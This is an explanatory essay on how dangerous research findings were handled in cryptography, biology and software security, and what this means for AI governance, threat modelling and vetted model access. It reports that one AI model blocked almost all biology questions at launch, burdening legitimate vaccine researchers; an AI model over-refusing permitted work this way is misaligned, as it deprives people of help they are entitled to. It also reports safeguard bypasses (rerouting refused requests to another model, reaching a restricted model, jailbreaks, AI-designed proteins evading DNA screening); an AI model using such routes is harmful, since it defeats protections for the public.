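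Accounts of what happened next conflict. Pierce wrote in 1984 that the scheme had failed because researchers mostly ignored it. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that it "remains in effect", with few requests for changes. Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps nobody formally ended it and authors stopped sending papers. The early count may also overstate authors' enthusiasm, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results.

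The scheme suited a small field. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to judge their work. As companies came to need encryption, more people entered the field, and fewer of them had any reason to consult the NSA.

Secrecy would not have held the idea back for long in any case. Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had come up with public-key cryptography around 1970. They called it "non-secret encryption", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ revealed this only in 1997, according to the University of Illinois' *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, but the Stanford researchers found the idea independently about six years after GCHQ did.

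Inman came to think that he had worried too much about foreign users adopting strong encryption. They did so more slowly than he had feared, while thefts of American designs showed him the harm that weak commercial security could do. He told Stanford Magazine that he would now ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. His change of mind is strong evidence in favor of publication because he had led the effort to restrain it.

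Secrecy did help defenders in one case from this period. In the 1970s the NSA suggested changes to a new encryption standard for banks and businesses. The National Research Council says some of these changes seem to have strengthened the standard against a form of attack that was not widely known at the time. Users got the protection without attackers learning about the method. But the standard also had a shorter key, which made it weaker, and outsiders who could not see the reasons for the changes suspected a hidden flaw.

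### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, two teams funded by NIH made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes to look for in viruses from wild birds. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

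The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials were to find a way to give the full papers to people with a good reason to see them, such as health agencies tracking the virus.

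In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work of this kind. The pause lasted about a year and allowed time for discussion, but it did not cover the results already in the papers. Fouchier had described his results at a conference the previous September, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. Any arrangement had to cover laboratories in many countries and comply with export and freedom-of-information laws. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

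The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The members now voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against, complained to NIH that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

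The six months of secrecy seem to have achieved little directly. They were far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, and too many people already knew the results. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but that is weak evidence that they were safe, since few people have both the skill and the wish to do so. The dispute had more effect later, by leading the US government to review such projects earlier. Reviewers who wait until a paper is ready for print have to choose between publishing dangerous findings and trying to withhold results that many people may already know.

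### Software flaws

Computer security researchers have to decide whether to withhold a finding so often that they have developed a routine, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. The maker writes a patch, a correction that users can install, and the finder then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker finishes in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the patch.

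The deadline exists because some software makers might otherwise keep a flaw secret to avoid an expensive repair, even while criminals are exploiting it. Publication also lets other programmers learn from the mistake and check that the patch works.

In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people to a fake version of their bank's site. Kaminsky told a small group of engineers, who met at Microsoft in March, and in July several companies released patches on the same day. He planned to explain the flaw a month later. Within two weeks of the patches' release, another researcher had publicly guessed most of it, and a firm that knew the details had accidentally confirmed them. The flaw had stayed secret long enough for the companies to write the patches, but many users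 had not yet installed them.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. This is one reason a flaw is hardest to keep secret once the repair has begun.

Estimates of how quickly others rediscover a software flaw vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied a private collection of secret flaws and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 6% of them in a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) used flaws that had already become public and estimated 15% to 20%. AI tools that search for flaws have probably raised the rate since then, which is an argument for shorter deadlines.

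The routine fails when nobody can make or deliver a repair. In 2012, European researchers told the maker of a chip used in car keys that they had broken its security. A software update could not fix the chip, and Volkswagen obtained a court order in England to block the researchers' paper. The researchers published it in 2015, two years late, with one sentence removed. The delay may have hindered some thieves, but it did not fix the cars already on the road.

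The bird flu papers had the same problem. No company could patch people's immune systems, and a 90-day deadline would not have changed that. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a patch, but it takes much longer to make and distribute, and not everyone will take it. Some biological safeguards, however, are software and can be patched.

### AI-designed proteins

In 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft began to test whether someone could use AI to get round the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Protein design tools can change a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while keeping its predicted shape much the same. The team designed more than 70,000 such variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them.

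The researchers then handled the problem like a software flaw, privately telling screening companies and biosecurity specialists and working with them on patches before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The patched programs caught on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work as the originals do. Nobody had made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous.

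The published paper describes the problem and the results but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants for access must explain who they are and what they need, and successful applicants sign a legal agreement. IBBIS can later release files that are no longer sensitive.

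This is close to what the advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers. In 2012, governments would have had to invent a system in a few months, during a public quarrel, whereas in 2025 an organisation was already willing to hold the files, and the authors and the journal agreed to use it. Withholding the data was also easier in 2025 because other scientists could understand the main result without it.

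Tiered access does not stop someone from repeating the work, since the design tools were openly available and the paper confirms that the approach can evade a screening program. The patches therefore matter more than the restrictions on the data, but they protect only customers of companies that install them. It is too early to say whether the access system works well. One useful test will be how quickly IBBIS approves a legitimate researcher whom nobody on its review committee knows.

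### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

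The fix is to switch to the post-quantum standards NIST has already issued, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to the companies, these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But a great many organisations have to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

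Rediscovery may come sooner than that. The two companies made their findings separately, though they do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs." Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which Flerov had to work out for himself. This would have been hard to avoid, because nobody can quietly persuade everyone on the internet to change their encryption, whereas Kaminsky could start with a small group of engineers.

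*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the warning came out in pieces and caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). That same day, the NSA and other government offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin's price plunged. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people, and it clarified that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

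Withholding the methods also makes the findings harder to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks openly, because neither affected any system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code. A subtler improvement may need a machine-checked proof, and often an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing. Cryptographers who have not been given access to the December findings cannot run the code or check a proof, and they cannot tell which of their systems to replace first.

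The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it does not settle whether to publish them. For now, withholding the methods seems right because a replacement exists and defenders need time to install it, but the case for secrecy will weaken as they do. The companies have set a date for their own switch to the replacement but not for publishing the methods, whereas a software researcher would normally have set a publication date at the start. Even a complete switch will not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, so there may be a reason to keep some details secret after 2027.

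## Which of these lessons carry over to AI?

The older fields mostly controlled things that are hard to copy, such as virus samples, chemical plants and uranium. An AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can easily copy them. The same model helps students, chemists and fraudsters. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Private companies pay for the leading systems, so rules attached to public grants do not apply to them.

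Each of these problems has come up before. Encryption software was also easy to copy, the Australian mouse virus surprised the people who made it, and companies without NIH grants could ignore the NIH Guidelines. AI has all of these problems at once, and most of the older tools worked only where at least one was absent.

### Review before the work begins

Biologists' committees check a written plan against known hazards, and a funder can refuse to pay. AI developers also plan large training runs well in advance, but the plan for a new general-purpose model looks much like the last one, with more data and computing power. It need not mention virology or hacking, even if the finished model turns out to be good at both.

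Developers therefore do most of their reviewing after training. Since 2023, leading companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI has a similar scheme and rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cyber capability (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

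This is better in one respect than what biologists do, because a developer can test the model itself, whereas a committee that reads a proposal has to guess at the result. The danger is also limited while the model stays on the company's own computers. But a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. OpenAI has seen people get stronger cyber abilities out of existing models by building better software around them and using more computing power, and concludes that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold". US biologists now have a duty to keep checking after approval, which may be the part of their system most worth copying.

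Companies also write their own thresholds, decide whether their models have crossed them and can change them later, whereas a biologist with a public grant has to satisfy at least a committee and a funder. A review just before public release comes too late to cover the months when only the company's staff use the model. In the forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) suggests that if a model is too dangerous for the public, people should also ask whether it is too dangerous for internal use.

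### Lists of dangerous items

The chemical schedules are useful because a chemist can look up a compound and see whether the rules apply. Nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model, because the model uses the same skill to find a security flaw for a thief as for the programmer who will fix it.

Governments have tried substitutes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Training computation is fairly easy to measure, but as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

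His own order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses ability instead. Agencies test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Secrecy may still be sensible, since the public chemical schedules show readers which poisons experts fear. The definition also leaves out biology, so a model that was dangerous only in that field would not qualify.

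### Inspection and control of materials

Chemical inspection works because plants are large and fixed in place, and because a treaty gives inspectors the right to enter. The data centres used to train leading AI models are also large, but no treaty gives inspectors the right to enter them, and looking at the racks of chips would not show a visitor what they were computing.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see much more, because it can check what customers ask. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Such monitoring does catch people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

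Refusing a dangerous request may not stop the user, who can take it to another AI model, just as a customer turned away by one DNA supplier can try another. In one of the biological cases, from May, a scientist asked Anthropic's model, Claude, for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic blocked the request, saying the work would have made the virus more dangerous. It later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform that evaded its regional restrictions and passed rejected requests to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

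The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic did not name the scientists it had blocked, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Such research can also help to make vaccines. A university or funder that knew the scientists would have been better placed to judge their aims, which is a point in favour of biology's system.

Advanced computer chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Few companies can make them, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Participants at the 2017 Oxford workshop discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a model off them without deleting the original, which would control the number of copies. Brundage and colleagues knew of no secure processors designed for AI at the time.

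Chip controls can slow a rival who wants to train a model. They do less against misuse, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a criminal can open an account with an AI provider. For biological weapons, the older approach of controlling materials is more promising. Ben_N would govern physical chokepoints such as DNA synthesis first, because controls there still work when safeguards on models fail. Fraud and hacking have no such physical step to control.

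### Funding conditions and codes

Universities obey the conditions on federal grants because they need the money. The companies with the most capable AI models do not need federal grants, and the July 2026 biology policy largely exempts computational research anyway.

The exception is biological AI tools, which are narrower models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. Academic laboratories build many of them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing for hosting these tools to developers who check who uses them. This might work better than a penalty, because a small laboratory would get something it wants.

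Codes can reach company researchers too. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Researchers from the big companies who wanted to publish there had to comply. Many wrote only a few general sentences. The next year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, in which harm to society was one item among many.

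Nobody seems to have shown that the statements changed what researchers chose to study. Authors wrote them after finishing the work, which is also when the reviewers of the bird flu papers first saw a problem. They were answering a general question, too, which is easy to do in general terms. The Spiez organisers got more from one drug company by asking it for a talk on how somebody could misuse its software.

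### From staged release to vetted users

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly fluent text, but published only a small version because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This staged release resembles the delay that computer security researchers allow before they publish a flaw.

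OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is better evidence that a company can delay a release than that the delay protected anyone. The nine-month delay gave other researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. But it did not keep the technology scarce, because two graduate students built a model of about the same size and published it in August, before OpenAI had released the full model. No disaster followed, but GPT-2 was weak by later standards and might have done little harm even if OpenAI had released it all at once.

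In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Two years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying this arrangement, which they called central access. They asked how it could last as computing became cheaper and more people learned to build such systems. It has lasted for many of the strongest models, though developers also publish the weights of capable ones.

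Central access lets a company refuse requests, but the company still has to decide which ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. A filter that checks only the question will turn away some honest people and help some dishonest ones. The paper proposes finding out who the user is when it is unclear whether a question is harmful.

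Companies began to do this on a large scale in 2026. In June, Anthropic launched one underlying model in two versions. When a user asks Fable 5, the public version, about certain risky topics, an older model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. By November, other organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

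OpenAI checks individuals as well as organisations. In April it began extending its cybersecurity programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists, described in its *Trusted access for life sciences*.

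| Scheme | What anyone can use | What vetted users can get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | The model with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology | The same model with fewer safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | General models with safeguards | Fewer refusals and, in the highest tiers, GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| OpenAI, life sciences | General models with safeguards | Mainline models for legitimate biological work, with separate access to GPT-Rosalind for frontier research |
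| Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures | The model over the internet | The weights, for academic and other non-commercial users |
| Carter and Butchello's proposal | Full release of tools at the lowest of four risk levels | Riskier tools, with stricter checks at each level |

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on without anyone watching, so Carter and Butchello would allow lighter checks on people who use a tool only over the internet. They add that withholding the weights achieves little if the developer publishes both the code and the training data, because a skilled person with enough computing power can rebuild the model. If the data are private or the training is very expensive, publishing the code does much less to spread the tool.

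### What is known about the effects

The best documented of these lessons is that safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because capable adversaries can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers, and offers to reduce it only for selected institutions with a service agreement with the company.

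A scientist at a small institute may have no such agreement. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, by a scientist working on a Lassa fever vaccine, supports safeguards but raises the concern that they will burden researchers in poorer countries more, because those researchers often study the diseases that the filters treat as suspicious. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff while developers monitor how people use the tools. This would save developers a lot of work, but it would do little for people with an unknown institution or none at all.

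Vetting also fails if someone can bypass it. In April 2026, a few members of a private online group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). A person with good credentials can also have bad intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. He would probably have passed most vetting checks.

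The benefits are harder to measure. Anthropic says its restricted models have helped defenders secure important software, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much misuse the checks have prevented.

### Government access before release

The June 2026 order set up a scheme that none of the older fields had in quite this form. Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order calls the scheme voluntary and says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. This rules out the "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, that some officials had earlier spoken of (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

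Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. Ben_N says that the department was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Access returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want such arrangements to become permanent. Officials approved a wider launch in July.

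Critics with different political views think the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could secretly favour one company over another. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

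Secrecy is the strongest part of the complaint. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns developers that the government can suspend their main products "under criteria the public has never seen".

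The NSA's arrangement with cryptographers in the 1980s was also voluntary, but researchers could ignore the agency's advice or appeal to a panel. An AI company that refuses a government request now has to wonder whether the government will respond with export controls. The findings from the government's early tests are unclear, so nobody outside government can say whether the tests have made the public safer.

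### Is AI more like cryptography than biology?

Brundage and colleagues gave four reasons in 2018 for comparing AI to cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms instead of physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. They thought governments might therefore apply the controls they had used on cryptography to AI, and advised governments to avoid this or be very cautious. The export controls of June 2026 bear out the prediction.

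The comparison between encryption and AI has held up only in part. AI's legitimate uses are as wide-ranging as expected. But a cheap phone can run strong encryption, while training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips. Encryption also has to be on people's own devices to protect them, so nobody could keep it in one place, whereas a company can rent out access to a model and keep the weights.

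Whether AI protects as well as harms depends on the kind of misuse. In computer security it clearly does both. Bobby Inman of the NSA wished he had asked how soon people could have encryption. That is also a good question to ask about AI models in computer security, and giving them to defenders first is a reasonable answer. In biology, AI may help to design a vaccine, but the vaccine must still be made and distributed, which is slow.

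The constitutional objection that helped cryptographers in the 1970s may also protect AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the US constitution's free speech protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to treat any system for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American judges rarely allow. If they are right, the US government has more room to control a finished model than the ideas behind it.

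Published research and downloadable model weights are much like encryption software, since nobody can take them back once they are released. A company that offers a model over the internet is more like a DNA synthesis company, because it can check who its customers are and refuse to serve them. A rule designed for one case will probably work badly for the other.

### Whether to copy biology's review system

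The main argument for copying other fields' risk reviews is that someone other than the developer should assess the risks. Brundage and colleagues noted that biologists and security researchers already assess some risks before publication, and called the debate over gain-of-function research a model of "healthy and necessary" discussion. *Know Your Scientist* borrows more from biology, proposing penalties for institutions that supervise their users carelessly. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (O'Prey and Teran), a report on a 2025 exercise about a fictional pandemic, found that existing security regimes could not deal with biological threats that AI makes possible, and recommended that governments set up institutes for AI safety and security.

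One objection is that the system fits AI badly, because a biology committee judges one project with one purpose, while no committee can review everything that millions of people might do with a general-purpose model. OpenAI argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Ben_N would use broad or permanent limits only as a last resort, fearing that they would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with an attack.

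Others would say the system has not worked well enough in biology to be worth copying. It depends on researchers to report their own work honestly. The 2012 list left out coronaviruses, and the special review process that began in 2017 handled very few projects. The American Society for Microbiology now fears that the newest rules will stop research needed in an outbreak.

These are good reasons not to copy the forms and attestations, but weaker reasons to reject outside review, which may be easier in AI than in biology. Thousands of laboratories work with microbes, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each releases a few a year. A small expert body could examine every one of these models if it could see the evidence and had to publish its reasons. It would only need to judge whether the company's tests and safeguards were good enough for the kind of release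 it planned, not assess each use.

How strict the review is should depend on how the model is released. If a company finds a problem in a model it hosts, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model the same day. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights, and users can remove the safeguards that came with them. Even Ben_N, who wants as few restrictions as possible, thinks publishing weights may need a stricter test beforehand.

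## How do experts from different fields build a threat model together?

An expert body that reviewed AI models would need a threat model to judge each company's tests, and no single member could write one alone. A group can build it in stages. It chooses a question and participants, agrees on definitions, maps the steps to harm, estimates how likely each step is, tests the result and decides what to publish. Most real exercises include only some of these stages.

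### Choosing the question and the participants

Workshop organisers need to specify who attacks, whom they attack and how, because a question like "Could AI help criminals?" is too broad to work with. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) got 560 possible combinations from established cybersecurity lists of attackers, targets and methods. They dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and kept a varied set in which AI seemed likely to matter.

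The choice of participants also matters. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI systems that would watch for outbreaks of any disease, including unknown ones. "Violet teaming" means examining a technology's benefits, its possible misuse and the remedies in a single exercise. The organisers invited outbreak researchers, people who build the technology, people who run or advise government programmes, and specialists in security and terrorism. They divided the participants into groups of four or five, with one person of each kind where possible.

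| Participants | What they supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | What models can do now and may do soon | Others take a test score as proof of a real-world ability |
| Specialists in the subject, such as biologists or fraud investigators | Which steps are hard in practice | They judge AI by an old model |
| Security and intelligence analysts | Who might attack, why and with what resources | They cannot say how they know |
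| Officials and people who run the systems | Legal powers, budgets and everyday routines | Others propose measures that no agency has the power to carry out |
| Companies | Records of real use and the cost of safeguards | They and the government want different things |

A threat model is less useful if one kind of expert is missing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that threat models for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, need both machine-learning and cybersecurity specialists. Without both, the threat models may be too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate how threats will change. At the outbreak workshop, policy specialists pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario lacked, so the group revised it.

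Experts can also disagree because they are answering different questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts a US National Academies report on biological misuse with one from RAND. RAND mainly assessed the latest language models and warned that they were approaching expert-level performance in biology. A biologist could accept that and still doubt that a novice with such a model would succeed in the lab.

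Companies and governments differ in their aims as well as in what they know. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where participants said that firms care most about speed, growth and survival, while officials care about deterrence and long-term security. An official may consider a safeguard modest, while a start-up with little money sees it as a threat to its survival.

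### Agreeing on definitions

Participants may use the same word for different things without noticing. The National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) describes a series of four workshops on biotechnology whose planning committee began by defining its terms. The committee defined a hazard as something that could cause harm, and a risk as how likely harm is under particular conditions. Bleach is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, but it poses little risk to a toddler while the cupboard stays locked.

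The Livermore participants defined a threat as capability combined with intent. By this definition, an AI model that can imitate voices is not a threat until somebody wants to use it for fraud. Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. An analyst who hears that a model is "high risk" may therefore ask who plans to use it, when the company has only measured the model's abilities.

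Workshop organisers can sort out some of this before anyone meets. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, advises them to send out the scenario at least a week ahead and to brief the facilitators together. Batalis and colleagues found that discussions sometimes wandered off topic or stayed abstract because participants lacked a shared background, and they suggest an introductory session or fuller reading material.

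### Mapping the steps to harm

Working backwards often helps. The group starts with the harm, such as a company losing money, and asks what must have happened just before it, then what must have happened before that. Engineers use a similar method, called fault tree analysis, to find out how a machine could fail.

The group also has to decide how finely to divide the steps. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But a group that spells out every detail may miss a route that an experienced investigator would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Experts may also picture different versions of each small step, so their combined estimates describe an attack nobody would carry out. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it, leave out anything the attacker doesn't need, and avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

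### Estimating privately, then revising

If the most senior person in the room says that a step is nearly impossible, others may keep their doubts to themselves. The Delphi method reduces this problem. In its classic form, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, in which the experts also talk to one another:

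1. Each expert makes an estimate alone.
2. The group discusses the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert may change the estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second set of estimates.

For each step, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. Discussion is most useful where the answers differ widely. If one expert says 0.1 and another says 0.6, they may be imagining different victims, and the group can then define the step better. The experts do not have to agree at the end, and a wide spread is worth reporting.

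Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, using past cases where they can. To estimate uplift, they ask experts to suppose an AI system can do tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete the step with that system's help. The organisers repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty so that they can update the threat model when a new AI system is tested, without calling the experts back.

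The researchers also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert in one field. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario and experimented with language models as extra estimators, with one expert looking for implausible answers. Giving estimates privately makes people less likely to defer to a senior colleague, but nine people with similar careers may still share a mistaken belief.

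### A worked example: payment fraud with a cloned voice

In this kind of fraud, a criminal imitates a company executive by phone and tells an employee to make an urgent payment. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists several cases. In 2019 the British subsidiary of a German energy company lost $243,000 to a caller using the cloned voice of the parent company's chief executive. In 2020 criminals used a cloned voice and forged emails to persuade a bank manager to authorise 17 transfers, at a cost of $35 million.

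The numbers in the table below are invented. They describe one criminal group before and after it gets an AI system that clones voices and researches companies.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the executive convincingly | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reach an employee who can pay, with a believable story | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Persuade the employee to pay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move the money before anyone stops it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
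| **Chance that one attempt succeeds** | **0.012** | **0.0288** |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 30 |
| **Expected successes per year** | **0.12** | **0.864** |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the probabilities of the four steps multiplied together. Without AI, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or about one attempt in 83. With AI, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0288, which is 2.4 times as high. In this example, AI doesn't change the probabilities of the last two steps, so the employee's caution and the bank's checks still stop most of the attempts that reach them.

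AI may also make each attempt cheaper, so the group makes more of them. If attempts rise from 10 to 30 a year, expected successes rise 7.2-fold, from 0.12 to 0.864. A threat model that included only the change in the chance of success per attempt would understate this increase by a factor of three.

The average of 0.864 successes a year is taken over many years and is not a probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 58%. The group calculates the expected annual loss by multiplying the average number of successes by the average loss from each. At an invented $200,000 per success, the expected loss rises from $24,000 to $172,800 a year.

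A single average doesn't show how widely losses vary, though. The $35 million case cost over 140 times as much as the one in 2019, so Murray and colleagues use ranges instead. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses, which a bank can use to estimate the chance of losing more than it can afford.

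### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Experts who estimate each step separately can easily get this wrong.

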